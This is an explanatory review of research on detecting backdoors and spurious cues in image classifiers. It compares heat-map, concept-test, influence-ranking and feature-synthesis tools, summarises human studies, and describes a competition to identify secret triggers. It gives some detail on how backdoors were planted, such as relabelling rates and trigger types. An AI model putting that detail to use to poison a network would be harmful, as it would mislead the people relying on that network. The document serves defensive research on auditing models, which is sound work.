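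### Watching a network learn a backdoor

He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, start with a clean network, train it on backdoored data, and save a copy at regular intervals. For each copy, they record the probability of the planted label and the share of the trigger that lies within the top 10% of highlighted pixels. If the tool works, the two should rise together, so they report the correlation between them. This method avoids having to decide how much of a trigger a map should cover.

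In one example with a small ResNet, the correlation was 0.979 for the plain gradient and 0.607 for LIME. The team concludes that Integrated Gradients and a smoothed variant of it can work well on complex data, where older tests had suggested that every tool fails. Those older tests measure how far the network's score drops when the experimenter deletes the highest-ranked pixels or words, but deleting features at random often lowers the score more.

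A tool can have a high correlation and still highlight too little of the trigger for a person to find it. If its coverage rises from 1% to 5% in step with the backdoor's probability, the correlation is 1, but the highlighted area still misses 95% of the trigger. The experimenter should therefore report the final coverage as well. Picking a tenth of the pixels at random would cover about 10% of the trigger, which gives a baseline.

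### Why the rankings disagree

These experiments give no consistent ranking of the tools.

| Researchers | What they planted | How they scored a map | Tools that did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues (2020) | Sky or bamboo background | Similarity to a mask | Depends on the mask |
| Casper and colleagues | Patches at random positions | Correlation with a mask | Occlusion |
| Lin and colleagues | Squares and other small triggers | Overlap of boxes; recovering rate | No clear winner on overlap; LIME on recovery |
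| Zhou and colleagues | Five kinds of artefact | Share of attribution in the region | SHAP |
| Yang and Kim | Objects that matter to only one network | Change between networks or pictures | Grad-CAM, TCAV, plain gradient |
| He and colleagues (2023) | A backdoor at successive stages of training | Correlation with the backdoor's probability | Integrated Gradients and a variant |

The results for SHAP show how much the score matters. Zhou and colleagues found that one version, GradientSHAP, was the best of their five tools. When Casper and colleagues tested it, it was among the ten tools that did no better on average than an edge detector. Zhou and colleagues added up absolute values, so negative attributions inside the region raised the tool's score, whereas they would lower a correlation that uses signed values. The baselines also differ. Random highlighting is easier to beat than an edge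 detector, which responds to the outlines in a patch as well as to those in the rest of the photograph.

The trigger probably matters more for occlusion. Casper and colleagues found occlusion the best of 16 tools on patches 64 pixels wide at random positions. Lin and colleagues used squares 60 pixels wide, and occlusion's overlap was about 0.54 in the corner but only 0.10 to 0.23 at random positions. They blame the fixed steps in which the blank square moves, which may not line up with the trigger. Their trigger's plain appearance may also contribute. Covering part of a large plain square leaves a smaller one, which the network may still recognise, so the score hardly drops, whereas covering part of a smiley face removes something distinctive. Changing the size of the blank square could easily reverse either result.

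Grad-CAM does well on tests of whether a large object matters, as in Yang and Kim's pictures, but badly on tests that score exact outlines. An engineer who suspects that a network relies on backgrounds could reasonably use it, but one looking for a small tag can expect at best a rough area.

Because a tool's results depend so much on these details, Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run. Before examining the real network, the engineer trains similar networks that are certain to use a known cue, and checks whether the planned tool highlights it. This is especially sensible for networks unlike the convolutional ones used to produce the scores above. A vision transformer, for instance, processes a picture as a sequence of square patches and usually has no final convolutional layer for Grad-CAM to use. But the dry run's value depends on which cue the engineer chooses. SHAP's results show that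 an engineer who tested SHAP only on watermarks would trust it too much on a shift in colour.

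## Testing whether people spot a defect they were not told about

In a localisation test, the experimenter knows the cue and supplies pictures that contain it. A 2022 paper by Adebayo and colleagues describes an engineer whose arthritis network relies on a hospital's tag, but who has no idea that tags might matter. The team tested whether heat maps, a concept test or influence ranking would alert her, by taking measurements on defective networks and running a study with 200 people.

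### Known and unknown cues

An engineer who already suspects the tag hardly needs an interpretability tool, because she can measure the network's spurious score by pasting the tag onto other X-rays. A tool would help her more if she suspected nothing.

In that case, she may miss the tag because she doesn't know it matters or because none of her pictures contain it. Suppose the network sorts X-rays into five equally common classes, and the tag appeared in every training picture from one class and no others. If her own X-rays come from the same source, one in five has the tag, and a sample of 20 includes at least one tagged picture with probability $1 - 0.8^{20}$, or 99%. If they come from a hospital that doesn't use tags, none will have it.

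The team defined three measures for heat maps. Here $f$ is a network that relies on the cue, $g$ is a normal network, $x$ is an ordinary picture and $x_c$ is the same picture with the cue. $E$ is the tool, $m$ is a mask that marks only the cue, and $S$ is structural similarity (SSIM).

| Measure | Formula | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue | $S(E(f, x_c),\, m)$ | The tool highlights the cue |
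| Cause for concern | $S(E(f, x),\, E(g, x))$ | The defective network's heat maps look normal, so the engineer gets no warning |
| False alarm | $S(E(g, x_c),\, E(f, x_c))$ | A normal network's heat maps look like the defective one's |

The team treats a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high, because two random images score close to zero.

The cause-for-concern measure uses only pictures without the cue, so it represents an engineer whose X-rays have no tags. None of the measures represents an engineer who has tagged pictures but doesn't suspect the tag. Testing that case requires a study with people, because the result depends on whether the engineer notices the tag in the heat map and realises that it matters.

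### Scores for the hospital tag

The next table gives average scores for the tag on hand X-rays. SmoothGrad, one of the four tools, averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the picture. The last row gives a variant of the false-alarm measure, $S(E(g, x_c), m)$, which compares a normal network's heat maps with the mask.

| Measure | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
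|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Normal network against the mask | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the first row that the tools highlight a visible cue, and that Guided Backpropagation does so best. The last row makes this less convincing. With the plain gradient, the similarity to the mask is 0.65 when the network relies on the tag and 0.56 when it ignores it, so reliance adds only 0.09. The difference is largest for Integrated Gradients, at 0.21. On knee X-rays, the difference ranges from 0.01 to 0.13. For dog breeds it is at most 0.07, and with the plain gradient the normal network's heat maps match the mask better than the defective network's (0.76 versus 0.71).

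The team takes the last row as evidence that the tools highlight the tag even when the network doesn't use it. This may be partly true, since printed letters have sharp edges and some tools respond to edges whatever the network has learned. But the mask is black everywhere except at the tag, so a dark heat map will match it well. If the tag covers 3% of the picture, a completely black heat map would have a similarity above 0.9, higher than any of the four tools scored. The team says its heat maps for hand X-rays were quite faint, which would raise their scores.

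False alarms matter because an engineer who suspects the tag and sees it highlighted may reject a sound network. She can guard against this by erasing the tag and checking whether the prediction changes.

### Reading the cause-for-concern score

A high score on the cause-for-concern measure is bad, and Guided Backpropagation scores high, at 0.75. The other tools score between 0.35 and 0.39 on hand X-rays, which is weak similarity on the team's scale. This means their heat maps for the two networks look quite different even when no tag is present. The team still concludes that these tools, too, fail to reveal reliance on an unknown tag.

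That conclusion could still be correct, because the heat maps of two normal networks with different seeds might differ just as much. The team's five normal networks of each kind give ten pairs to compare, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

Denain and Steinhardt's anomaly score, applied to Integrated Gradients, flagged their overlay networks on photographs without numbers, which suggests that a cue can affect heat maps of pictures that don't contain it. But their test requires a dozen normal networks for comparison. An engineer who has only the defective network must judge from its heat map of an untagged hand whether something is wrong, and that heat map can differ from a normal network's without looking wrong.

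The team also notes that false-alarm scores are typically higher than cause-for-concern scores, and infers that the tools are more likely to raise a false alarm than to warn of a real defect. This doesn't follow, because a tool that gives a useful warning has a low cause-for-concern score. The false-alarm scores may be higher only because they are measured on pictures with the tag. A tool that responds to sharp edges will outline the tag for both networks, which makes their heat maps more alike.

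### A cue that is hard to see

The known-cue scores were much lower for networks that relied on a blurred background, between 0.13 and 0.35 across the four tools and three tasks. On hand X-rays, the plain gradient scored 0.21, and Guided Backpropagation, the best tool for the tag, scored 0.13. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the tools can't reliably reveal when a network relies on blur.

The mask may explain part of the drop. For the blur it presumably covers the whole background, so a faint heat map that matches the tag's small mask will match the blur's mask badly, whatever the network uses. The low scores are also hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which lists similarities to the right answer of 0.70 for the plain gradient and 0.92 for Guided Backpropagation, again for networks that rely on blur in hand X-rays. The paper doesn't define the abbreviation for this measure,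 but its values for the tag are fairly close to the known-cue scores. If the appendix values and the low scores are meant to measure the same thing, at least one set is wrong, and the failure on blur is less certain than the paper suggests.

Even an accurate heat map would be of limited use here. It would highlight the background, but the engineer would still have to work out whether the network was using the blur, the brightness or marks left by a particular scanner.

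### Concept tests

TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate pictures that show the concept from pictures that don't, using the values they produce in one layer of the network. This gives a direction $v$ that represents the concept. The sensitivity of class $k$ to the concept, for a picture whose layer output is $h$, is

$$\nabla_h f_k(h) \cdot v$$

The result is positive if moving the layer's output slightly towards the concept raises the score for that class.

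For the hand X-rays, the team chose concepts that a radiologist would consider when judging a child's age, such as finger joints and the wrist. They used 325 pictures for each concept and trained the linear classifier 100 times to avoid picking out a concept by accident. They then tested whether the concept scores of a defective and a normal network could have come from the same distribution.

When the cue was one of the concepts tested, the test revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. When the team compared only the anatomical concepts, it found no significant difference between defective and normal networks, so an engineer who didn't think to test for tags would have had no warning. TCAV did better on false alarms, since it did not indicate that normal networks relied on the cues.

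If the team compared few scores, its failure to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. The team used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. With six scores from each network, this test gives a significant result only if the two sets hardly overlap. The paper doesn't specify how many scores the team compared.

A tool that finds concepts automatically would help an engineer who doesn't know which ones to test. One such tool, ACE, cuts pictures into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. Adebayo and colleagues found that segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried and was ineffective for stripes and blur. That rate might be enough for the tag, because twenty tagged pictures would yield about five segments that show it, and an engineer might notice them.

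*Visual concept ranking*, a more recent tool, orders a set of named concepts by how much a model uses them. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), researchers applied it to a model that takes both text and pictures and was asked to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. One of the top concepts was "wiring". The X-rays that activated it most strongly showed pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, which indicate that a doctor already suspected an illness. The engineer would not need to suspect wires herself, but "wiring" would have to be in the set. Since nobody planted this shortcut, the example also can't show how many other shortcuts the tool missed.

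### Influence ranking

Influence ranking estimates how much the loss on a test picture $x_t$ would change if a training picture $x_i$ counted for more. The formula is

$$I(x_t, x_i) = -\nabla_\theta L(x_t)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss, and $H$ for the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The estimate can be inaccurate for deep networks, so the team trained a linear model to imitate each network and calculated influence on that instead. The outputs of the imitations and the originals had a correlation of 0.87.

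For a test picture with the cue, the defective network's top-ranked training pictures included more pictures with the cue. This held for the tag, the stripes and the blur. But the engineer has to start from a tagged picture and then notice that the top-ranked pictures have tags too. If she starts from an untagged picture, she has no reason to expect tagged ones near the top.

A common quality check for influence rankings could mislead an engineer into trusting a defective network more than a normal one. The check measures how many of the top-ranked training pictures belong to the same class as the test picture, on the assumption that a good network learns a class from examples of that class. This share went up when the network relied on a cue, probably because the cue occurred in only one class during training, so the pictures that contain it also have the same label.

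### How 54 people rated dog classifiers

Adebayo and colleagues had already tested heat maps on people in their 2020 study. They recruited 54 participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80% of them reported experience with machine learning. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw images of four dogs at a time, with a network's labels and heat maps, and rated whether the network was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They also gave a reason for each rating.

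All the networks were ResNet-50s that classified ten breeds of dog. One was normal. Another was trained on images in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and a blue sky for Chihuahuas. A third had a randomised last layer, and a fourth was trained on random labels. The team also tested the normal network on breeds that were not in its training data.

Participants rejected the networks with random layers or labels, and also the normal network when it was shown unfamiliar breeds, mainly because the predicted labels were wrong. They hardly needed heat maps to see this. A network trained on random labels should get about one dog in ten right, so it would label all four dogs correctly only about once in 10,000 attempts.

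The network that relied on backgrounds was a better test of the heat maps. Participants saw dogs in front of the same backgrounds as in training, so the network presumably labeled them correctly. The table gives the ratings for this network and the normal one.

| Tool | Normal network, median (mean) | Background-reliant network, median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) |
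| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) |

The team emphasises that ratings for the background-reliant network were scattered and some participants still recommended it. But the ratings depended strongly on the tool. Participants rated this network lower on average than the normal one when shown the plain gradient (by 1.5 points) or SmoothGrad (by 1.8 points). With Integrated Gradients, they rated it 0.2 points higher. So two of the three tools may have helped people notice the defect.

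The photographs could also have lowered the ratings, since a dog pasted in front of a waterfall looks odd even without a heat map. However, participants who saw Integrated Gradients heat maps also saw pasted backgrounds and did not lower their ratings. A control group that saw the labels without heat maps would have given a clearer answer.

For each tool, most participants said the defective network's heat map did not highlight what they had expected. Some of them evidently noticed a problem but did not think it serious enough to reject the network.

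### Ratings from 200 people, told or not told

In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues randomly chose which of 200 participants to tell about possible spurious cues. The participants again judged dog-breed classifiers, this time with SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence ranking, except for a control group that saw only predictions. Everyone rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier for use. The table gives the median ratings.

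| Explanation | Not told: normal | Not told: defective | Told: normal | Told: defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The team concludes that no tool led uninformed participants to clearly reject the defective network, and that only TCAV led informed participants to reject it. A median of 3 is the middle of the scale, so participants who gave that rating were undecided. An undecided engineer might investigate further or release the network anyway.

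The tools still lowered ratings of the defective network among people who did not know about the cue. Their median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the tools, and the team found these differences statistically significant. With influence ranking, the normal network's rating also fell to 3, so the tool made people more doubtful of both networks without helping them tell the two apart. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal network's rating stayed at 4.

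Comparing the ratings for the two networks also casts doubt on the conclusion about TCAV. Informed TCAV users gave the defective network a median rating of 2 and the normal one 3. Uninformed users gave them 3 and 4, also a one-point difference. Being told about the cue lowered both ratings by a point, so it may have made TCAV users more cautious without making them better at recognising the defect. Medians are coarse, so comparing the full ratings might still reveal an improvement.

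Even a one-point difference could be accidental. Informed participants who saw only predictions, with no explanation, gave the defective network a median rating one point higher than the normal one. Either the defective network's predictions looked better, or the medians can shift by a point by chance.

The paper omits two details that would help interpret these ratings. It doesn't specify whether participants saw pictures containing the cue. If they didn't, SmoothGrad could not have highlighted it. It also doesn't specify whether the TCAV chart for uninformed participants included a score for the cue. If it did, the experimenters had already done the hardest part of the task, which is thinking of the right concept.

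A warning can help people even if it doesn't name the fault. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments, using fictitious tissue samples, on ways to make people more critical of a biased AI system's advice. According to its full title, warnings reduced the bias people picked up from the system. Adebayo and colleagues could have separated the effect of caution from the effect of knowing the cue by adding a group told only that the network might have a hidden fault.

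### Rating a network or naming its fault

People can give a defective network a low rating without noticing its defect, perhaps because they dislike noisy heat maps. In the 2020 study, participants who saw Integrated Gradients maps gave the normal network an average rating of 2.81, while those who saw plain gradients gave it 3.88. Both groups rated the same network, so the difference must come from the heat maps or the choice of pictures.

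Asking people to name the fault would be more informative. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes a similar test with a model that discriminated by race or gender. The researchers added different amounts of padding to the model's explanations, asked crowdworkers about its performance and fairness, and read the free-text answers to see whether people had noticed the discrimination. As the title indicates, the padding led to unjustified support for the model. The study was not about heat maps, but experimenters could analyse answers about an image classifier in the same way, by counting how many mention the tag.

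Another option is to test whether people can predict what a network will do. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin and colleagues ran such a test with 1,150 online participants. People studied pictures alongside a network's answers and heat maps, and then predicted its answers for new pictures. Unlike ratings, these predictions can be marked right or wrong. The researchers included uninformative heat maps as a control, in case people pay more attention when part of a picture is highlighted.

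One of their networks classified images as huskies or wolves but was biased towards the background. Participants who had seen heat maps from Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad predicted this network's outputs better than those who had seen no explanation. This is good evidence that heat maps can teach people about a spurious cue. The weaker results for dog breeds are consistent with this, because judging whether a network is fit for use is a different task from learning to predict its outputs from many examples. A small tag might also be harder to notice than a whole background.

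No heat map helped participants predict when a network would make mistakes on ImageNet photographs. Colin and colleagues point out that a heat map shows which parts of an image a network uses but not what it detects there. If a network confuses two similar animals, its heat maps may highlight the animal's head whichever label it outputs, so they would not help anyone predict the label.

### Whether experts do better

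Both studies by Adebayo and colleagues used dog breeds, which many people know. Participants could check the labels themselves, so they may have paid less attention to the explanations. The team acknowledges this for the 2020 study and doesn't know whether people would still rely on labels in a task where they have no expertise. Of the 200 participants in 2022, only 30 were machine-learning researchers and 21 were practitioners, while 52 had no familiarity with the field. The 2022 paper doesn't break down the ratings by experience, so the professionals may have done better than the medians suggest.

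A randomised study of hospital clinicians gives some reason to doubt that expertise is enough to spot a defect. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4% when clinicians saw a standard model's predictions and explanations, and fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. Explanations did not make up for the bias, even though they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80 (an example from University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). However, the clinicians were trying to diagnose patients and had no instructions to audit the model, so they might have noticed more if their task had been to find faults.

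Experts can also distrust a network that has no known defect. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven clinicians judged heat maps from a network that diagnoses a muscle disease. They complained that the highlighting was broad and generic. Five distrusted the network completely, and the other two leaned towards distrust. The study had no planted defect or second network for comparison, so there is no way to tell whether they were right.

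In the 2026 survey *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, senior radiologists named biased training data as a main concern. The survey leaves to future work the question of whether explanations can reveal this bias. Adebayo and colleagues have trained the X-ray networks needed to test this, some with a hidden tag and some without. They would have to show both kinds to radiologists who don't know about the tag and ask them what each network relies on.

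## Testing whether a tool can reveal the trigger from the model alone

An engineer may have no pictures containing the smiley emoji that makes her network output "bullfrog". Her heat maps for "bullfrog" will then highlight frogs and ponds, even if the tool is accurate. Feature synthesis doesn't need such pictures, because it searches for an image that makes the network give the suspect label. In 2023, Casper and colleagues tested nine synthesis methods on the twelve backdoors they had published and asked 1,000 people to identify the triggers.

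### Which triggers an engineer's own pictures lack

Ordinary photographs don't contain the pasted patches or painted styles, but some contain forks and spoons. Casper and colleagues relabelled about 1 in 1,500 training photographs for each object, and at that rate about 33 of the 50,000 validation photographs would show a spoon. The spoon backdoor works 24.2% of the time, so the network would label about eight of them "lawn mower". The network also makes more than 12,000 ordinary mistakes on the validation set, or about a dozen per label. An engineer who suspected the lawn mower label could look through the roughly twenty photographs that wrongly received it and would probably notice the spoons.

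Casper and colleagues similarly argue that an engineer who already has pictures with the trigger may learn as much from studying how the network handles them as from an attribution tool's heat map. The object triggers can still test whether synthesis works, but the patches and styles are closer to its intended use, where the engineer has no pictures with the trigger to examine.

### Searching for an image

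A synthesis method changes an image step by step to raise the score of the suspect label. If nothing restricts the search, it soon reaches a high score, but the image usually looks like noise, because networks react strongly to faint patterns that mean nothing to people. Each method therefore limits the images it can produce. Several of them solve some version of

$$\max_{z}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\log p_k\big(t(G(z),\, x)\big)\Big] - \lambda R\big(G(z)\big)$$

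Here $z$ stands for the numbers the search may change, $G(z)$ is the patch they produce, and $t$ pastes this patch into a random photograph $x$ at a random position. The network assigns probability $p_k$ to the suspect label $k$, and $R$ is a penalty for unwanted properties, weighted by $\lambda$. Averaging over many photographs and positions rules out patches that work in only one place.

For an adversarial patch, $z$ is the colour of each pixel. The penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages speckles. TABOR, a method for reconstructing triggers, also searches for a mask that determines where the pattern covers the photograph. It penalises large patterns because its developers were looking for triggers of a few pixels. They had found larger and more complex triggers difficult to recover. Casper and colleagues reproduced TABOR's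 results on small triggers, then adjusted its settings for ImageNet. For style triggers, they let the pattern cover the whole picture.

Robust feature-level adversaries rely on an image generator, a network that turns random numbers into realistic pictures. The search changes values inside the generator instead of changing pixels directly, so it can find only patches that the generator can produce. Casper and colleagues tested this existing method under the name RFLA-Perturb, along with their own version, RFLA-Gen, which adjusts the generator's weights. RFLA-Perturb produces one patch per search, while the adjusted generator produces a new patch for each set of random numbers.

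Feature visualisation generates a whole image that strongly activates one unit of the network, rather than pasting something into a photograph. Casper and colleagues represented the image in two ways. The Fourier version builds it from waves of different frequencies. The CPPN version uses a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, which favours smooth shapes. They applied both versions to the output unit for the suspect label and to ten units in the layer before it.

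To choose those ten units, they doubled each unit's activation on validation photographs and kept the ones that raised the suspect label's score most on average. In ResNet-50, this score is a weighted sum of the activations $a_j$, with weights $w_{kj}$, so doubling one activation raises the score by $w_{kj}a_j$. Ranking units by the average of this product favors units that are active on many photographs over a unit that responds only to a rare trigger. Suppose one unit has a weight of 0.1 and an activation of 0.5 on every photograph, so its average is 0.05. A unit that responds only to forks might have a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 5, but only on 1 photograph in 100, so its average is 0.025. The fork unit ranks lower even though it contributes 50 times as much to the score when a fork is present.

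### Finding photographs that work like a synthetic patch

Even a clear synthetic image can be hard to describe, and the network may be reacting to a detail in it that people don't notice. Casper and colleagues' second method of their own, SNAFUE (search for natural adversarial features using embeddings), therefore gives the engineer photographs to look at. It starts with ten synthetic patches for the suspect label and a library of 265,457 pictures, which don't need labels. It runs them all through the suspect network and records the activations in the second-to-last layer. It then looks for pictures whose activations resemble those of a patch, measured by the cosine

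$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the two lists of activations. Units on which the ten patches disagree count for less. If a unit's activation has a mean of 2 across the patches and a standard deviation of 0.5, its weight is $1 - 0.5/2 = 0.75$, and if the standard deviation exceeds the mean, the weight is zero. SNAFUE takes the 300 closest pictures, pastes each into 50 photographs, and keeps the ten that raise the suspect label's probability most.

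SNAFUE can find only triggers that are in its library, and it misses some of those. When Casper and colleagues added the four patch triggers to the library, the right patch appeared in the top ten for only two of the four backdoors. One of SNAFUE's filters may explain the misses. To avoid returning pictures of bullfrogs for "bullfrog", SNAFUE rejects any picture for which the network ranks the suspect label among its ten most likely answers. But a backdoored network may well rank "bullfrog" that high for the emoji by itself, and the filter would then reject the correct patch. The emoji and the clownfish work on any picture, so they are most at risk of being rejected. The green star and the strawberry also need a wallet or a red wolf, so they should pass. Casper and colleagues don't report which two patches SNAFUE missed, but rerunning the search without the filter would show whether the filter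 caused the misses.

The filter also lets some uninformative pictures through. When the suspect label was "Indian elephant", SNAFUE returned African elephants. In other cases, the ten pictures shared either no obvious feature or too many. For one confusion between dog breeds, several pictures showed brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, any of which could have been the cause.

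Unlike most of the tools, SNAFUE has also found faults that nobody planted. It found that pasting a picture of a cat onto an envelope can make an ordinary ResNet-18 answer "carton", and that pasting a young child onto a tandem bicycle can make it answer "tricycle". Casper and colleagues ran 5,000 searches between pairs of classes that the network often confuses and kept ten pictures from each, or 50,000 in total. Of these, 6.9% caused the intended mistake at least half the time, compared with 10.4% of pictures cut from the target class itself. When they tried unrelated classes, aiming to make the network mistake clothing for traffic-related objects such as fire engines and street signs, only 1 picture in 1,000 worked at least half the time.

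### What 1,000 people recognised

For each backdoor, every method generated 100 images, and Casper and colleagues kept the ten that best met the method's objective. They asked people which of eight options the ten images resembled. The options were pictures when the trigger was a patch or style, and words when it was an object. The wrong options were similar to the trigger in colour or meaning. Nine groups of 100 people each saw the results of one method, and a tenth group saw the results of all nine together. Nobody took more than one survey, because the answers would have carried over from one to the next.

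The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four triggers of each kind and over all twelve. Guessing would give 12.5%.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Fourier, inner units | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Fourier, output unit | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| CPPN, inner units | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| CPPN, output unit | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
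| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA-Gen | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

RFLA-Perturb was the best single method at 47%. The group that saw everything got 49%, not a significant improvement. The three methods that use a generator or photographs did best on objects, where people chose the right word about three times in four. The objects were by far the weakest backdoors, so a backdoor that works less often isn't necessarily harder to reveal. It probably helps that a generator trained on photographs can draw a sandwich more easily than a flat green star.

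The ranking of the methods could easily change with other triggers. RFLA-Perturb beat the CPPN output images by 10 points on average, but it was 74 points ahead on sandwiches and 36 behind on the green star. With only twelve triggers and a lead that varies this much, the standard error of the average lead is also about 10 points. Results can differ just as much between closely related methods. For the fork, 98% of people recognised the trigger in RFLA-Perturb's images and 1% in RFLA-Gen's.

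Such disagreement is a reason to run several methods, as Casper and colleagues recommend. If people had seen only the most helpful method for each trigger, 72% of their answers would have been correct. That figure is somewhat inflated, since the best of nine results is partly due to luck, but it is far above the 49% that people got right when they saw the images from every method. For the donut trigger, people were right 86% of the time with RFLA-Gen alone and 45% with the full collection. The useful images were in the collection, but people apparently couldn't tell them from the misleading ones. An engineer could do so by testing the network. If some images resemble a donut and others a shell, she can run photographs of both through it and see which ones it labels "spoonbill".

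Casper and colleagues conclude that visualising inner units helps less than visualising the output unit. Their evidence comes from the CPPN images (24% against 37%), since both Fourier versions did no better than guessing. They suggest that a trigger usually activates a combination of units, and that single units add distracting features. Their choice of units may also have contributed, because it favours units that are active on ordinary photographs. A fairer test would use the inner units that differ most between the backdoored network and a normal one.

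### Wrong answers that are not guesses

If people either recognised a trigger or guessed uniformly among eight options, 47% correct answers would mean that about 39% recognised it, since $(0.47 - 0.125)/0.875 \approx 0.39$. But many of the results are too low to be consistent with uniform guessing. Nobody chose the correct option for the elephant skin or the wood grain in the CPPN output images. If all 100 people had guessed uniformly, the chance of no correct answers for a given trigger would be $0.875^{100}$, or less than 2 in a million. The images must have led people to particular wrong options.

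Images can also lead people to the right option by accident. Casper and colleagues suspect that this happened with TABOR, which scored 45% on jellybeans and did better than any other method on styles. Its images looked essentially like random noise, but the noise may have looked more like jellybeans than like the other options. The percentage for a single trigger is therefore weak evidence unless it is very high. To measure the effect of accidental resemblance, an experimenter could produce images for the same labels from a normal network and survey another 100 people. If 45% of them also chose jellybeans, TABOR would have revealed nothing about the trigger.

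No method was generally successful at revealing style triggers. Adversarial patches, the two RFLA methods and SNAFUE are limited to a patch, whereas a style changes the texture of the whole photograph. TABOR and feature visualisation can cover the whole picture, but they weren't generally successful either. A search over styles might do better. It would repaint photographs in the styles of many different pictures and keep the styles that produce the suspect label. People might still find the resulting style hard to recognise, because a repainted photograph shares only colours and textures with the picture of jellybeans that supplied the style.

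### A competition with four secret triggers

Casper and colleagues then turned their test into a competition. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* offered $4,000 for a new method that helped people identify the twelve published triggers at least half the time. It offered another $1,000 for identifying each of four secret object triggers by any means. Entrants knew the wrong label that each secret trigger produced but not what the object was.

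According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, a team led by Yun won the main competition with a new record, followed by Moore and colleagues, Nicolson, and Tagade and Rumbelow. The score to beat was 49%, but the text of the competition report by Casper and colleagues doesn't give the winning percentage. All four entries were new methods.

Yun and colleagues' method, RFLA-Gen2, adjusts an image generator until its patches produce the suspect label, as RFLA-Gen does. It adds a penalty for patches that look like the label's class and compares the suspect network with a normal one. Training with a backdoor may make a network start to confuse the planted label with other classes that resemble the trigger. For example, if the suspect network confuses "lawn mower" with "ladle" more than the normal one does, the trigger may be spoon-shaped. For object triggers, RFLA-Gen2 checks whether the network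 classifies a generated patch as one of these newly confused classes.

Moore and colleagues' FEUD (feature embeddings using diffusion) first synthesises a rough patch, with a penalty for resembling the suspect label's class. A second network, which matches images to text, then describes the patch. Finally, a diffusion model, which gradually turns noise into a picture, redraws the patch using the description. The organisers judged FEUD's images the most realistic of the four entries.

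A realistic image can still be wrong if the description used to redraw it was mistaken. In Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024), FEUD's description of the fork trigger mentions a fork on a plate, and its description of the donut trigger mentions three donuts in a bag. But it described the apple trigger as "someone holding a blue and green object in their hands".

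Tagade and Rumbelow designed Prototype Generation to avoid this problem. It changes pixels directly with very few restrictions, because they think strong restrictions can produce sensible-looking images that don't reflect what the network learned. It generates several images for the same label and pushes them to differ, in the hope that one will show the trigger. At first, the method maximized the label's score, but this mostly brought out the class's ordinary features and hid the trigger. They then switched to an objective based on cosine similarity. The images still tended to show ordinary features instead of the trigger, and Tagade and Rumbelow warn that the method may be hard to use for backdoors on a large scale.

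The results favour strong restrictions, at least for these triggers. Of the four methods, RFLA-Gen2 came first and Prototype Generation last. But the experimenters deliberately chose triggers that the public would recognise, and a generator trained on photographs is well suited to drawing recognisable things. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* advised entrants to expect this. For a fault with no familiar name, such as an odd texture from a particular camera, a strongly restricted method might produce a clear picture of something else.

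### Guessing without options

Five entrants also tried to name the secret triggers, including Nguyen, who used SNAFUE. A tick marks a correct guess.

| Entry | Spoon ("lawn mower") | Carrot ("drum") | Chair ("coho salmon") | Potted plant ("punching bag") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| TextCAVs | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| FEUD | ✓ | Basket | ✓ | ✓ |
| Prototype Generation | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | Christmas tree |
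| SNAFUE | ✓ | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

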